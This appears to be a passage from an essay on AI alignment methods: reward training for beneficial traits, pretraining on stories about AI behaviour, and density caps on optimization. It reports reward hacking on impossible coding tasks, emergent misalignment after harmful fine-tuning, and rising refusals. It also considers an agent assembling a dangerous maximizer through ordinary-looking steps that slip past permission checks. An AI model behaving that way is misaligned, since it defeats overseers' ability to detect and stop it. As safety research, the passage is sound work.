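Developers can limit drift to try to keep a low rate low, and they can also try to lower it further. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported trying this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk.

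One of the conversations involves a choice similar to that between a mild plan and a maximizer. A manager wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in fifty minutes, which would mean changing the firmware. The rewarded answer is to look first for a fix that doesn't touch the firmware and, if there isn't one, to update only a few robots that are charging, with a way to undo the change.

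A comparison model had the same amount of training, all on standard data. The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and three results were significantly worse. When the researchers restricted the added conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, so it had learned something broader than medical caution.

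Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant gain, so the choice of reward mattered, not just the topics. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, but the model also did better where neither version refused, so refusals don't account for the whole gain. The model improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations drawn from real user traffic, which are less recognizable as tests, though the average gain was only 3.6 points.

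The training also seemed to make good behaviour harder to remove. After the team fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before reinforcement learning. But that model hadn't had the standard reinforcement learning either, so the extra resistance could come from a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

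These results provide little evidence about behaviour that was already rare. On impossible coding problems, for example, the health-only model's score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is a big improvement but still leaves plenty of hacking. A method that makes common misbehaviour less common might also reduce a one-in-a-million launch rate, or it might have no effect on it, and an evaluation with a few hundred questions is too small to show which.

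### Starting earlier, in pretraining

When Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6% even on questions for which they had generated no stories.

The difference also remained after all the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training to become assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model initially trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model initially trained with the added stories.

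Developers can use the method without pretraining a new model from scratch. Adding the stories only in the last 1% of pretraining gave a rate of 15.2% after assistant training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. The stories lowered the average score on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points.

The result looks weaker in a larger test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

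On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. On a varied set of chat tests, the model was at least as well aligned with either kind of document as with none, and the two kinds did not differ consistently. On tests with agents, such as coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the three copies had about the same average score.

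Oddly, stories about bad AI helped as much as stories about good AI. OpenAI suggests that both make alignment more prominent to the model, which may make good behaviour easier to learn. Tice and colleagues saw something similar in their smaller models, where the version trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI was less misaligned after assistant training than the ordinary version. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, or that another kind of document might work better. Still, the benefit disappeared in the agent tests, which are the more relevant ones here because launching a maximizer is something an agent does.

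Alignment pretraining also did not protect models from emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues tested for it. This fits the earlier evidence that a low starting rate protects poorly against bad demonstrations. A low starting rate would be more useful with a density cap, because the cap limits the final rate to a multiple of the starting rate. If better pretraining made launches five times rarer, the limit on their rate under best-of-100 sampling would also be five times lower.

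### Does limiting optimization cost too much?

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AI safety raises the objection that limiting optimization sacrifices too much capability. For density caps, the loss is easy to calculate, because a cap of A limits a model's success rate to A times the reference model's. If the reference model succeeds 20% of the time, a cap of five allows a 100% success rate. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a 100% success rate requires a cap of 100,000, which would also let a one-in-a-million launch rate reach 10%.

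Dividing the work into smaller pieces doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose a job has ten stages and the reference succeeds at each with a probability of 20%. A cap that lets actions at each stage become up to five times as likely allows the model to succeed at every stage. It also allows a sequence of ten actions to become almost ten million times as likely, so a model could assemble a maximizer over the same ten stages. A person who inspects the work between stages could stop that, but the inspections would slow the job down.

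Part of the performance loss comes from limiting the wrong thing, and better methods can avoid it. The KL term completely prevented the model from learning the swapped-symbol arithmetic, whereas interleaving allowed normal learning with less misalignment. A chi-squared penalty can permit the same gain on an ordinary task as a KL penalty while putting a much lower cap on rare behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model did better than its comparison on graduate-level science questions (76% against 72%) and on a software engineering benchmark (31% against 23%). However, their method changes what the reward favours instead of limiting optimization, so it avoids the performance loss only by giving up the guarantee that a limit provides.

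Developers could also raise the reference's success rate before they apply a cap. If demonstrations of a good method raise it from one in 100,000 to 20%, a cap of five leaves enough room for training to raise it the rest of the way. Training on demonstrations is also fine-tuning and could spill over into other behaviour, so the developers would have to measure the launch rate again before relying on the cap.

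A narrower limit might interfere less with useful work. The hospital's system could search freely for a better arrangement of shifts but need agreement from several models, or a person's permission, before starting any new process. This works only if someone can recognize when a maximizer is being launched, and a model that builds one in forty ordinary-looking steps may never make a suspicious-looking request.

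The objection is strongest for tasks that the reference model almost never completes. No cap can distinguish a brilliant one-in-a-million plan from a dangerous one, and people most want a more capable system for these tasks. The objection is much weaker for the rota, because ward managers already produce acceptable ones. Picking the best of a hundred attempts might therefore give the hospital most of the improvement it wanted, using a hundred times the compute.
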